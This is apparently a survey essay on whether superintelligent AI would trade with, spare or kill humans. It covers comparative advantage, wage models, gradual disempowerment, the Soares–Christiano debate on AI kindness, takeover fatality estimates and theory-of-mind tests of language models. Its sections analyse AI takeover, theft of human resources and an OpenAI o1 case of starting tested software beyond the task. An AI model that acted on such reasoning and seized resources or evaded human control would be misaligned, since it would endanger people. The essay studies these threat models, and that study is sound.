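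Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a harder communication problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025). He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes short memoirs by the humans. In the first, people build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters. No ant could have asked them to study disease, so they never have, and they don't know what to do when a sickness wipes out colonies. In another, people have identified a deadly fungus but may take only actions that ants would recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from the nest but can't use an antifungal.

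More freedom causes different problems. In one memoir, people who get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony have started farming anteaters to kill more of them. Some ants get eaten as a result, and nobody could explain to an ant what an anteater farm is. In the last memoir, a Council debates what ants would want if they understood physics, and an engineer sends some ants off at close to the speed of light.

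Conitzer is writing about an AI that already wants to serve people, but the gap in understanding would affect bargains too. People can use a contract to rule out only the harms they can describe. Ants might get a builder to promise never to dig up their nest, but they wouldn't think to mention pesticide. So Grace may be right that simple exchanges need few shared concepts, but an agreement that protected people for centuries would need far more. Conitzer allows that AI might never be as far above us as we are above ants, in which case people could still follow its reasoning with enough help, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that.

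### Comparative advantage

Economists have long answered the fear of a rival who is better at everything with the idea of comparative advantage. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, explains it with two farmers. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, while Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but to grow one more banana she gives up 2 carrots and Adam gives up 4. If they trade 3 carrots for a banana, Adam gives up 3 carrots for it instead of 4, and Betty gets 3 carrots for it instead of 2. Each has a comparative advantage in the crop they can grow by giving up less of the other crop than their partner would. Hendrickson thinks people who expect machines to do all the work have overlooked this.

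The example assumes that Adam has enough to eat and that Betty can't take his field. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* drops the second assumption. An AI might buy a cat video from you, but if it could make 500 videos with the energy you used to make one, it would much rather have the energy.

Suppose a person needs 10 units of energy a day to live, and a day of their work produces goods worth 2 to an AI. The AI can produce goods worth 50 from each unit of energy, so it could make the person's goods itself with 0.04 units. It will therefore pay at most 0.04 units for a day's work, which is 1/250 of what the person needs to stay alive. The principle of comparative advantage still holds, and someone who already owns 10 units a day can earn a little extra by selling their work, but someone who owns nothing can't live on the wage.

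The AI can also gain far more by theft than by trade, so trade benefits both sides only while people's resources are secure. Trading brings the AI less than 2 a day, and seizing the energy brings it 500. If a failed attempt meant losing only the day's trade, the AI would do better to try whenever its chance of success was above 2/500, or 0.4%.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that we should take little comfort from the fact that countries with stronger armies usually trade with weaker neighbours instead of invading them. Much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, and a conqueror has to spend time and effort winning over the people and rebuilding the infrastructure. Wars also damage the invader, and voters may object. An AI that wanted only the land and energy would have no use for the population.

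Comparative advantage shows who should do which job to produce the most, but doesn't predict what anyone will earn. Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that it also assumes everyone's labour goes on existing, when it isn't always profitable to buy a horse enough hay to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that the world's horse population has fallen by 40% since 1890, and Europe's by 90%. Many of the remaining horses have owners who enjoy them and don't need their labour.

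Yudkowsky also considers whether people could trade with superintelligences to keep Earth's sunlight. He compares this to selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Arnault might like Oreos very much, but he can buy one for less elsewhere.

This depends on AI becoming a cheaper substitute for people in every kind of work, once physical upkeep is counted. In a discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one participant argued that if AI were a perfect substitute for human workers, it would make sense to stop feeding people and put the same resources into more AI labour. Another accepted the reasoning but doubted that AI would be a perfect substitute.

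### Human work after AI can do everything

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, worked out what would happen to wages if the premise were true. He assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

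where $L$ is human labour, $Q$ is the computing power devoted to that work, and $\alpha$ is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. Because the two terms add, a worker is worth the computing power she saves. If $4 of computing could do an hour of bookkeeping, no bookkeeper could charge more than $4 an hour. Workers would move to whatever job saved the most.

People might keep some jobs. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which doesn't have to. Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but they may never take over some supplementary work. The cost of automating that work still limits what it pays, because employers would automate it if people charged more.

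Total income keeps growing with computing power while wages do not, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$ operations a second and that the world's computers might one day perform $10^{54}$. Even at the higher figure for the brain, eight billion people would perform less than one operation for every $10^{26}$ performed by computers.

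Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. Suppose a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way. They could earn their old wages there, so a competitive market must pay them at least as much to stay. The argument works if human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land, workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it, and wages could fall. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still rise, and that people own the land. The main doubt, in a world with a superintelligence, is whether people could keep owning it.

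In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Seth Benzell and Fradkin connect this model with the ants. They describe a hope that an AI would keep people around to trade with because even an AI has better and worse uses for its time, and they suggest that Restrepo has formalised this hope. Restrepo has shown that human work could keep some value, but a small positive value needn't cover a person's upkeep. He also thinks people would lose the sense that others need them. If half of us stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but in his model "we would not be missed".

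The economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), who discussed the paper in *Discussion*, were less sure that workers would gain. They point out that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also think the owners of AI companies might become rich enough to gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then be paid less than the value of what they produced. But they doubt that computers can replace people in every job. For example, spectators value sport because human beings are struggling to win, so a faster machine could not replace a sprinter.

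In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas expects a "relational sector" to grow out of such preferences, selling things that people value partly because a person provided them. He told Patel in a 2026 interview that human involvement would stay scarce when automation had made much else abundant. This sector could support many jobs, but its customers are people. An AI that doesn't care whether a human did the work has no reason to pay extra for it. If people lost their wealth, they could still value each other's work but would have no money to buy food from the machines.

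### Institutions that no longer need people

Restrepo's workers keep their wages and land because some institution protects them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such protection depends on people being needed. Governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. These systems also can't run without human workers, and Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much this dependence matters because we have never seen a society without it.

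About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If its taxes came from AI companies instead, it would have much less reason to care whether its citizens had a say. Past regimes did terrible things to their people, but their need for soldiers, clerks and farmers limited how badly they could treat everyone for long.

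This can happen without any AI plotting against people. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. The winner can then spend its profits lobbying for laws that help it replace more people and persuading the public to accept those laws. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable while almost all economic activity comes to serve something other than them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Making each AI obey its designers wouldn't prevent either outcome, because the AIs could be doing what competing companies and governments asked of them.

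Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Their votes have force because officials, police officers and soldiers, nearly all of them people, accept election results. If machines did those jobs, the force of those votes would depend on whoever controlled the machines.

The scenario also depends on timing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this account and a similar one, points out that both rely on AI progress continuing without interruption. If progress stalled while important jobs still needed people, those people would keep their bargaining power. Slow progress could also give voters time to secure a share of the new wealth while politicians still needed them.

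### Could law make cooperation worthwhile?

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed in 2024 that people could make themselves safer by giving AIs some legal rights. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's has little to gain from peace if the owner can switch it off, alter it or take everything it produces. People also have reason to fear the AI, so each side may do better by striking first. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI could then pursue its goals by trading, and every profitable deal would give both sides more to lose from a fight. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, future gains could make peace worthwhile even for an AI that cared nothing for people.

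The law would also have to deter theft. In the energy example, let $p$ be the AI's chance of seizing a person's 10 units, and let $L$ be what it loses if it fails. Theft doesn't pay if

$$500p - (1-p)L \le 2, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad L \ge \frac{500p-2}{1-p}$$

With an even chance of success, a penalty of 496 is enough. If the AI succeeds 99% of the time, the penalty has to be 49,300. No penalty is large enough for an AI that is certain to succeed.

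So the proposal depends on rough parity of power, at least in the sense that people can still catch and punish an AI that breaks the rules. It looks most promising for AIs that are somewhat more capable than people but still depend on human workers or infrastructure. Even then, an AI that can own property can accumulate enough of it to stop needing people, so the rights that encourage it to cooperate now could help make it so powerful that it later has no reason to.

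The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that if there are many powerful AIs, people could be protected even if they have no power of their own. The AIs will need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and they may hesitate to rob people in case that weakens the laws they all rely on. But Eriksson's objection to sharing with the permanently dependent applies here too. If AIs can easily tell people from AIs, they can enforce one another's property rights and ignore ours, as many human societies upheld property law among citizens while seizing land from non-citizens.

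Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, hope for a negotiated peace. They would guide AI firmly at first, as parents do with a small child, and gradually hand over authority as it proved cooperative. They reject Totschnig's proposal that, when each side could destroy the other, humanity's best option may be to surrender first to build trust. But they admit that people couldn't enforce any agreement once AI had surpassed them. From then on, people's safety would depend on the AI having formed moral norms of its own.

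### Would people stay interesting?

People might keep some value even if nobody needed their work. When Musk launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said that a maximally curious AI would be good for humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. Mossakowski and Grass sum up a similar idea as "Surprise the AIs!" They think people's creativity, emotions and unpredictability could provide something that AIs can't generate for themselves, which would give AIs a motive to cooperate and to keep granting people rights.

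A curious AI would probably learn something from people that it couldn't learn from rocks, but it might not need many of them. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people can estimate the whole population's answer to a yes-or-no question to within about 3 percentage points, and a poll of 10,000 to within about 1, so the eight-billionth person would add almost nothing. A defender could reply that nobody can find out what a civilisation will do next by sampling a few of its members. This is a better argument because it gives the AI a reason to leave a whole society undisturbed and watch it. But the AI would still have to prefer this to whatever else it could learn with Earth's energy, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it could design minds that interested it more.

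Being interesting can also be dangerous: collectors kill and pin butterflies because they find them interesting. An AI fascinated by human unpredictability might learn more from a famine than from a quiet year, and if it valued surprise, it could cause such events itself.

Axios reported in *Elon Musk* that Musk himself said humans had pushed the other primates into small corners of the world, including zoos, and that this was one possible outcome for us. Scientists have studied mountain gorillas closely for more than half a century. About a thousand are left, in two small areas of forest.

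## From 2023: the dispute over whether an AI would care a little

Mountain gorillas survive partly because some people want them to, even though nobody needs them. A superintelligence that needed nothing from people might similarly spare them because it wanted them to survive. It wouldn't have to care much, because leaving Earth to people would mean giving up only a tiny part of what it could reach. Since 2023, researchers have argued over how little care would be enough and how likely an AI is to have it.

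### From indifference to death

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares asks why an AI that is completely indifferent to people and every other living thing wouldn't leave us alone.

His answer begins with the large amount of energy stored in living things. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI could use that energy to think faster or to launch its space probes sooner. The Sun offers far more, but the AI can take both. If it cares about nothing on Earth, its decision depends only on whether the energy here is worth more than the effort of collecting it.

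If the AI surrounds the Sun with collectors to take its energy, forming a Dyson sphere, Earth will freeze and people will die even if the AI never touches the planet. People are also a danger to the AI because a species that has built one superintelligence can build another. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to take people apart than to watch all of them closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

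Some people object that humans haven't killed all the cows, or all the horses that cars put out of work. Soares replies that cows will last only until people can make something more useful from their atoms, and that horses are still here because some people enjoy having them. He accepts that an AI would spare people if it enjoyed having them more than anything it could build from their atoms. But he thinks making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

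### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied in the comments on Soares's essay. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he thought Soares had explained the reasons poorly. He wanted to know how much an AI would gain by killing everyone.

Christiano treats the energy in living things as negligible. An AI that spared people would lose more through delay, because growing industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year. Delay matters because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies are lost this way each year, so a month's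 delay would lose about one sixty-billionth of them. Christiano estimated that sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources in total.

A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100. People spend far more than that on things they care about only slightly. Christiano's examples include preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods who probably don't exist.

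His argument implies a simple rule. Let $c$ be the share of its resources that an AI would have to give up to keep people alive, and let $w$ be the largest share it would be willing to give up for that purpose. It spares them if

$$w > c$$

Moral inconsequence means $w$ is zero, and an AI with no concern for people would kill them for any gain at all, as Soares says. But if $c$ is a billionth and $w$ is a millionth, the AI would be willing to spare people even if doing so took a thousand times as much. The same arithmetic makes slight hostility dangerous, since an AI that mildly preferred people dead would lose almost nothing by killing them.

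Christiano's 50% comes mostly from cases in which $c$ is much larger. If powerful AIs are fighting one another, a lead of a few days could win one of them a much larger share of everything, so waiting for people's sake might mean losing the war. He thought this was the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. A weaker AI might kill many people during the takeover itself, to carry out a threat or because it had no other way to stop them from fighting back. An AI might also be so impatient that a month mattered to it, or want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Christiano considered all of these more likely than an AI killing people for their resources because it didn't care about them at all.

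Soares expected one AI to pull ahead so decisively that any fight over resources would be short. He also said his essay was only about an AI with no regard at all for people, and added a note at the top saying so. Carl Shulman, another researcher, still objected. He argued that most people care more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies, so a claim that everyone will almost certainly die needs to be right. He compared the claim to climate activists falsely saying that a missed emissions target will soon kill everybody. In reply to the point about rival superintelligences, Shulman said an AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to every person and still use far less than a trillionth of its resources.

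An AI might also have a selfish reason to spare people. It might one day meet aliens who would reward it for keeping them alive, or suspect that it was in a simulation run by a civilisation that had kept control of its own AI and rewarded simulated AIs for sparing the weak. If sparing people took only a billionth of the AI's resources, even a small chance of a reward could be enough. Soares agreed that an AI might store people's brain patterns and sell them to aliens, but he doubted that anyone who hoped an AI would leave us alone had this in mind. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, found bargains of this kind more promising than an AI's kindness. But he pointed out that people can offer such a reward only if they have some real chance of keeping control of AI, which means that the bargain protects them less as that chance shrinks.

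### Is human kindness a fluke?

Christiano's low bar still requires an AI to have some regard for people. In a second exchange with Soares in 2023, he defined kindness as caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist and caring that they get what they want. He measured it by the share of resources someone would spend on this.

The words "happen to exist" matter because an AI that merely liked human-shaped things could replace us with better ones, just as someone who only likes the look of cows might prefer a well-made statue. Christiano thinks people also care a little about what the actual cows want. People kill cows for gain, but they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

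Christiano estimated that humanity gives much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting weak creatures. A millionth of the world economy is about $100 million a year, and people spend far more than that on conservation alone. They also kill tens of billions of chickens a year for cheap meat. Both facts fit the rule, because people have some regard for chickens, but sparing them would cost a lot more than a trillionth of what people have. Christiano argued that anyone confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth of its resources must expect it to be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only highly intelligent species we know.

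Soares had already argued in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that humans are a poor guide to whether an AI would be kind. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and so have more children, but an animal might instead win allies through a long record of honesty, or by having a mind that others could easily read. Even a species that did adopt some of its partners' goals might lose patience sooner than humans do, or guard against different kinds of cheating. Soares notes that power tends to corrupt people, and that a different sort of power might corrupt an AI in a way nobody knew to look for.

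He also thinks kindness may depend on people using the same machinery to model themselves and others. In an AI, many separate parts might serve the function that pain serves in us, and perhaps none of them would respond when the AI models a person in pain. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the general point in *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of their book's supplement. Someone who had seen only biological arms might expect a robot arm to need soft skin and something like blood, not knowing that other designs could do the same job.

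Yudkowsky gave his own reasons why humans turned out kind. Our ancestors traded favours but weren't clever enough to track exactly who owed what or who was related to whom. Their neighbours were usually their allies. They used empathic simulation to predict one another. They came to believe in gods and in moral truths. And evolution changed them little after they became clever enough to see which kindnesses didn't benefit them. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky concluded that aliens might have about a 5% chance of being kind, and AIs trained by current methods almost none.

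Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the same list. If many separate things make a species kinder, another species will probably have some of them, or others like them. If there are ten such causes, for example, and another species has an independent, even chance of having each, the result depends on how many are needed. If any one is enough for slight kindness, the species has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of lacking it, but if kindness requires all ten, the species has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being kind. Christiano saw no sign that humans needed the whole combination, especially for amounts of kindness as small as a trillionth.

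This is a good argument about aliens, who would also have evolved. It is weaker for an AI, which may have none of the ten causes because it has no relatives or ancestral allies. Christiano answers that an AI's training supplies other causes. Developers train it to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and then reward it for treating people well or at least for seeming to. He thinks these pressures are at least as direct as the ones that shaped humans. He also expects an AI's preferences to be messy, like ours, and a mind with many unrelated preferences has many chances to include a kind one. If each of a thousand independent preferences had one chance in a thousand of being kind, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. If they all came from one source, they might all be kind or all be indifferent.

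Christiano considered whether he was committing the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, painting the target around the bullet hole, by choosing a human trait and then asking whether AIs would share it. He thought that would be a fair complaint about a taste for art, which people ask about only because they have it. But he thought any species about to build a superintelligence, whatever its own traits, would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it.

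Christiano made one large concession, which was that an AI will eventually stop being kind if developers train it for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious disadvantage. Evolution mostly stopped shaping humans once they were clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets more capable.

### Many ways to care

Soares granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on giving people what they want in exactly the right way, people alive now might well have an enjoyable future. But he doubted that an AI would do this in exactly the right way.

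An AI might satisfy people's preferences by granting their wishes, for example, and only the most careful people might survive having their wishes granted. Teenagers often hold foolish philosophies, and an AI that granted every wish might let them commit to one permanently. Soares also asks what an AI should do with a baby. A baby has no idea what growing up is, so it doesn't want to grow up.

Soares doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they wanted, but not if he could spend the same $5 helping them become creatures that understood friendship. He thinks people who met a young alien civilisation would also want to teach the aliens about friendship, whether or not the aliens had asked. An AI might likewise use a trillionth of its resources to create an improved version of humanity that we would regard as a replacement.

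Christiano thought this made ordinary decency sound much harder than it is. If you try to help someone and they hate what you're doing, you normally stop and try something else. He imagined a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. One member hopes that humans, who gain nothing by killing them, will let them live as they like. Another is sure that humans will insist on changing them in a way as bad as death. Christiano found the first much more reasonable, because people's usual idea of respecting others includes letting them run their own lives.

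Asking people what they want would prevent most of the disasters on Soares's list, but only if the AI treats a refusal as a reason to stop. An AI that cared about people's pleasure but not their choices might ask and then carry on despite a refusal.

Habryka also worried that an AI might stop caring about what people want once it thought its values through. People once cared about the spirits they believed made their crops grow. Their descendants stopped thinking in those terms, without ever deciding to be cruel to the spirits. A superintelligence might come to see "what existing people want" as a similarly confused idea. It might also decide that kindness doesn't require giving special weight to the minds that happened to be alive in the 2020s. Habryka thought his own values might well change in the same way.

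Soares had argued in 2022 that reflection could destroy an AI's kindness in a more ordinary way. Suppose an AI notices that it feels kindly only towards people it can see on camera. It could resolve the inconsistency by extending its kindness to everybody or by getting rid of the kindness. Premise 4 of the social-cognition argument requires that the AI extend it.

Christiano replied that Habryka was really making a claim about what humans would do if they thought for long enough. Christiano didn't believe that they would give up 99% of their kindness towards existing creatures. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found it implausible that most people would, on reflection, want to use everyone's resources for something better.

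Soares shifted a little. He came to think there was plausibly at least a one in a thousand chance that an AI would keep people around and reshape them to suit itself instead of killing them. He was unsure whether he was more than 90% confident in his overall view.

### A little sunlight

In September 2024 Yudkowsky replied to people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he asks how much energy a superintelligence would give up by leaving a hole in a Dyson sphere so that sunlight could still reach Earth.

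Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius $r$ on a sphere whose radius is the distance $d$ between them. The share of sunlight that falls on it is

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{r}{2d}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

which is slightly less than half a billionth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he would hardly notice it was gone. He has to want to.

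Readers objected that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for others would have been right. One argued that Arnault turns down strangers because there are so many of them. Giving $77 to each of the world's eight billion people would cost him over $600 billion, but there is only one Earth to save. Another noted that people are asking the AI to let them keep something they already have, not to give them a gift. A sceptic replied that an AI might see many equally deserving causes, including all the earlier AIs that led to it, and that humans hadn't set aside much land for the species they drove extinct.

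Yudkowsky said he had meant something much narrower, that the size of the solar system doesn't help people if the AI doesn't want them to live. Christiano's rule gives the same answer when $w$ is zero. An AI that did want people to live wouldn't need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. The essay is therefore a sound reply to people who rely on the size of the solar system alone, but, as one reader complained, it doesn't answer Christiano.

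The case for indifference also needs a reason why an AI would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky's simplest answer is that companies keep the AIs that persist with hard problems. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he argued, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. His example of persistence was OpenAI's o1, which was being tested on breaking into a piece of software. The software had failed to start, so o1 found a way to start it and made it output the answer. This is evidence that training for difficult tasks produces persistence, but a model can be persistent about a task without wanting unlimited energy.

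An AI might not face the choice for some time. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg have designed a swarm of solar collectors that would take about three decades to build with material from Mercury. Because each collector helps to build more, Earth would lose only a few per cent of its sunlight in the first 28 years and nearly all the rest in the last two or three.

### Niceness and human-like minds

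The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this debate too easily treats values as preferences about what to make out of matter. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), he points out that the paperclip maximiser, or "Clippy", wouldn't be safe just because it made something better than paperclips. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible would also have a use for your atoms, because a human body is an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

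He thinks niceness would stop it, and by niceness he means giving some weight to other people's preferences in their own right. He borrows a case from Yudkowsky, who asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped inside a computer built by very slow aliens with different values. Fridman could probably escape and kill them all, but he wouldn't, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was because Fridman is nice. A nice person would treat the aliens' wish not to die as a reason in itself not to kill them.

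Carlsmith connects this with respect for boundaries. He imagines people who love making paperclips. They obey the law, pay for their own wire and fill their garages with boxes of clips. Their neighbours might think the garages are wasted, but wouldn't feel entitled to seize them. If such people became rich enough to own most of the galaxies, Carlsmith would consider it a terrible waste, but everyone else could still live safely and comfortably. So an AI could have very strange tastes without threatening anyone's life.

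Respect for boundaries would protect people in a different way from Christiano's rule. Someone who respects boundaries leaves his neighbour's house alone without calculating whether he could put its materials to better use. A commenter on Soares's essay thought that AIs trained on human culture might well acquire a general respect for boundaries. They wouldn't need any special fondness for humans, and they would leave intelligent octopuses alone for the same reason. But people often override boundaries when the stakes are high enough, and an AI might decide that gaining a galaxy justified doing so.

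Carlsmith's essay doesn't try to settle whether AIs will be nice, but he took up a related question in a talk in December 2025. He had joined Anthropic by then but was speaking for himself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange, alien drives, just as evolution produced a taste for sweetness rather than a desire to spread one's genes. Carlsmith replied that our ancestors couldn't have wanted to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. But a language model learns human concepts of honesty and kindness from human text before developers start training it to be good, so that training can use them.

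Even AIs' failures can look human. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models sometimes began to behave badly in general, as if they had inferred what sort of person writes such code. Carlsmith still thinks that AIs may turn out alien in important ways. They aren't human, they sometimes reason in bizarre language, and image-recognition systems can mistake a slightly altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus. But most of these systems work well on most new pictures. He argues that an AI's strangeness would cause disaster only if it appeared in the situations that matter and led the AI to seize power.

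A human-like AI might not be safe either. Carlsmith noted that an AI is in a situation that would be awful for a human being, and a mind with human reactions might resent it. A model can also learn a concept without adopting it as a goal, and it learns about both kindness and revenge from the same text.

### New estimates in 2025 and 2026

Commenting on Soares's essay, Greenblatt guessed that misaligned AIs that took over would have a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people and, if they did, a two-in-three chance of killing everyone. He later lowered the first estimate to about 20%.

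His fullest account is *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else might reward them for it. He sees a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for instance because the AIs were racing one another or never got round to a minor priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that people would survive the AIs' industrial growth. He raises this slightly because the AIs might care much more than the minimum.

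That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial growth would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone. He then adds 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and 5% for extinction caused by the takeover itself, which raises the chance of extinction from 15% to about 25%. If humanity survives, he still expects about 35% of people to die. Overall, he expects a takeover to kill about half of all people.

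A commenter thought that Greenblatt had misunderstood what it means to care a little. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys peaches rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI might slightly prefer a world with people in it and still never give up a galaxy for them. Greenblatt answered that he meant a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large that was in absolute terms. He thinks people often care in this way, since even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

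On Redwood Research's own site, a reader described an AI that loses 1 point for each human death and gains 1,000 for each star it can use. The reader offered this as an example of an AI that would slow down to spare us. Killing eight billion people would lose it 8 billion points, the value of 8 million stars. But if it could reach 10 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, a delay that lost it even a trillionth of those stars would lose it a billion, so it would kill everyone to avoid the delay. It would still leave a hole in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth, because that would use less than a billionth of one star's output. An AI that puts a fixed value on human lives may therefore spare people when only one solar system is at stake, but kill them when sparing them would delay its expansion across the universe.

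Competition could also favor AIs that don't care about people over those that care slightly. If AIs keep building new AIs, and the kind ones grow more slowly by a billionth in each generation, they fall behind by only a millionth after a thousand generations. But if protecting people means building shelters that slow each generation by 1%, the kind AIs end up with less than a ten-thousandth of what they would otherwise have had after the same number of generations. Greenblatt thinks AIs would probably agree to stop racing before that happened. He also points out that a kind AI could compete as hard as any other at first and help people once it was secure, though that would be too late for anyone who had died in the meantime.

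The reader on Redwood Research's site gave at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even slightly about people or have some outside reason to act as if it did. If that figure replaces Greenblatt's 85% and the chance of failure stays at 20%, people have only about a 10% chance of surviving the AIs' industrial growth. No experiment has measured how likely an AI is to care or act as if it did, and most of the disagreement about extinction after a takeover is over that probability.

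In 2026 Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, praised Greenblatt's work but gave a much grimmer estimate. Levin saw a 63% chance that superintelligence would kill fewer than 1% of people, but expected about 89% of people to die if AIs took over. One reason was that a misaligned AI might not calmly weigh what it would lose by sparing people against the galaxies it could gain. A physics experiment might overturn its whole picture of the world and lead it to try to kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

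## From 2023: whether socially skilled models cooperate

If understanding other minds led an AI to cooperate with them, language models should have become more cooperative as they got better at understanding people. Researchers have tested models on both since 2023. Models have become much better at understanding people, but only some have become more cooperative, and others have become far less so.

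### Sam and the bag of popcorn

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested language models on stories like those used to study when children develop theory of mind. In one, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn, but the label says "chocolate", and she can't see inside. The model has to complete one sentence about what the bag contains and another about what Sam believes it contains. To get both right, it has to keep track of Sam's false belief as well as the truth.

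Kosinski argued that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did well on such tasks. Others replied that its success depended on the exact wording. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) summarises the dispute. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it was full of chocolate. Kosinski then made the test stricter. In the version he published in 2024, a model received credit for a story only if it got eight variants right, including some in which nobody is mistaken. GPT-4 passed 75% of the 40 stories, about as many as six-year-olds do.

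A model that can identify what people believe may still fail to predict what they will do. In one story from a test that Yuling Gu and colleagues published in 2024, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. The crisps are mouldy, but the can is closed. On stories like this, GPT-4o almost always identified what the character didn't know, but it predicted what she would do next only about half the time. A model that reasoned before answering was much better at predicting this.

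By 2026 researchers could learn little from testing models on the children's stories. Even Mistral 7B, the smallest model in Carauleanu and colleagues' study, always answered correctly when asked where Bob would think an object was. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that held a contest for harder problems. One speaker, the psychologist Geoff Bird, urged researchers to abandon inadequate tests. The organisers think AI systems still lack the efficiency, generality and sensitivity to context of human thinking.

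Current models can pick up subtle social signals. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner with a computer-drawn face. After each round, the model saw an uncaptioned picture of the face. A partner who looks sorry after cheating you may behave better next time, but the same look after you both cooperated probably means it wishes it had cheated. In one game, Claude 4.6 wrote that a partner's sad expression after cheating suggested genuine remorse. It defected anyway, explaining that the partner might otherwise learn that cheating had no consequences.

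### The public goods game

Many of the experiments on cooperation use a game in which players contribute to a shared pool. Four players each have 10 tokens and decide how many to put in. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including anyone who gave nothing.

If everybody contributes everything, the pool grows from 40 tokens to 64 and each player gets 16. If one player keeps her tokens while the others contribute theirs, the pool grows from 30 to 48 and each player gets 12, which leaves the free rider with 22 tokens and the others with 12. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 10.

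In general, a player who starts with $e$ tokens and contributes $c_i$ ends the round with

$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha \sum_j c_j}{N}$$

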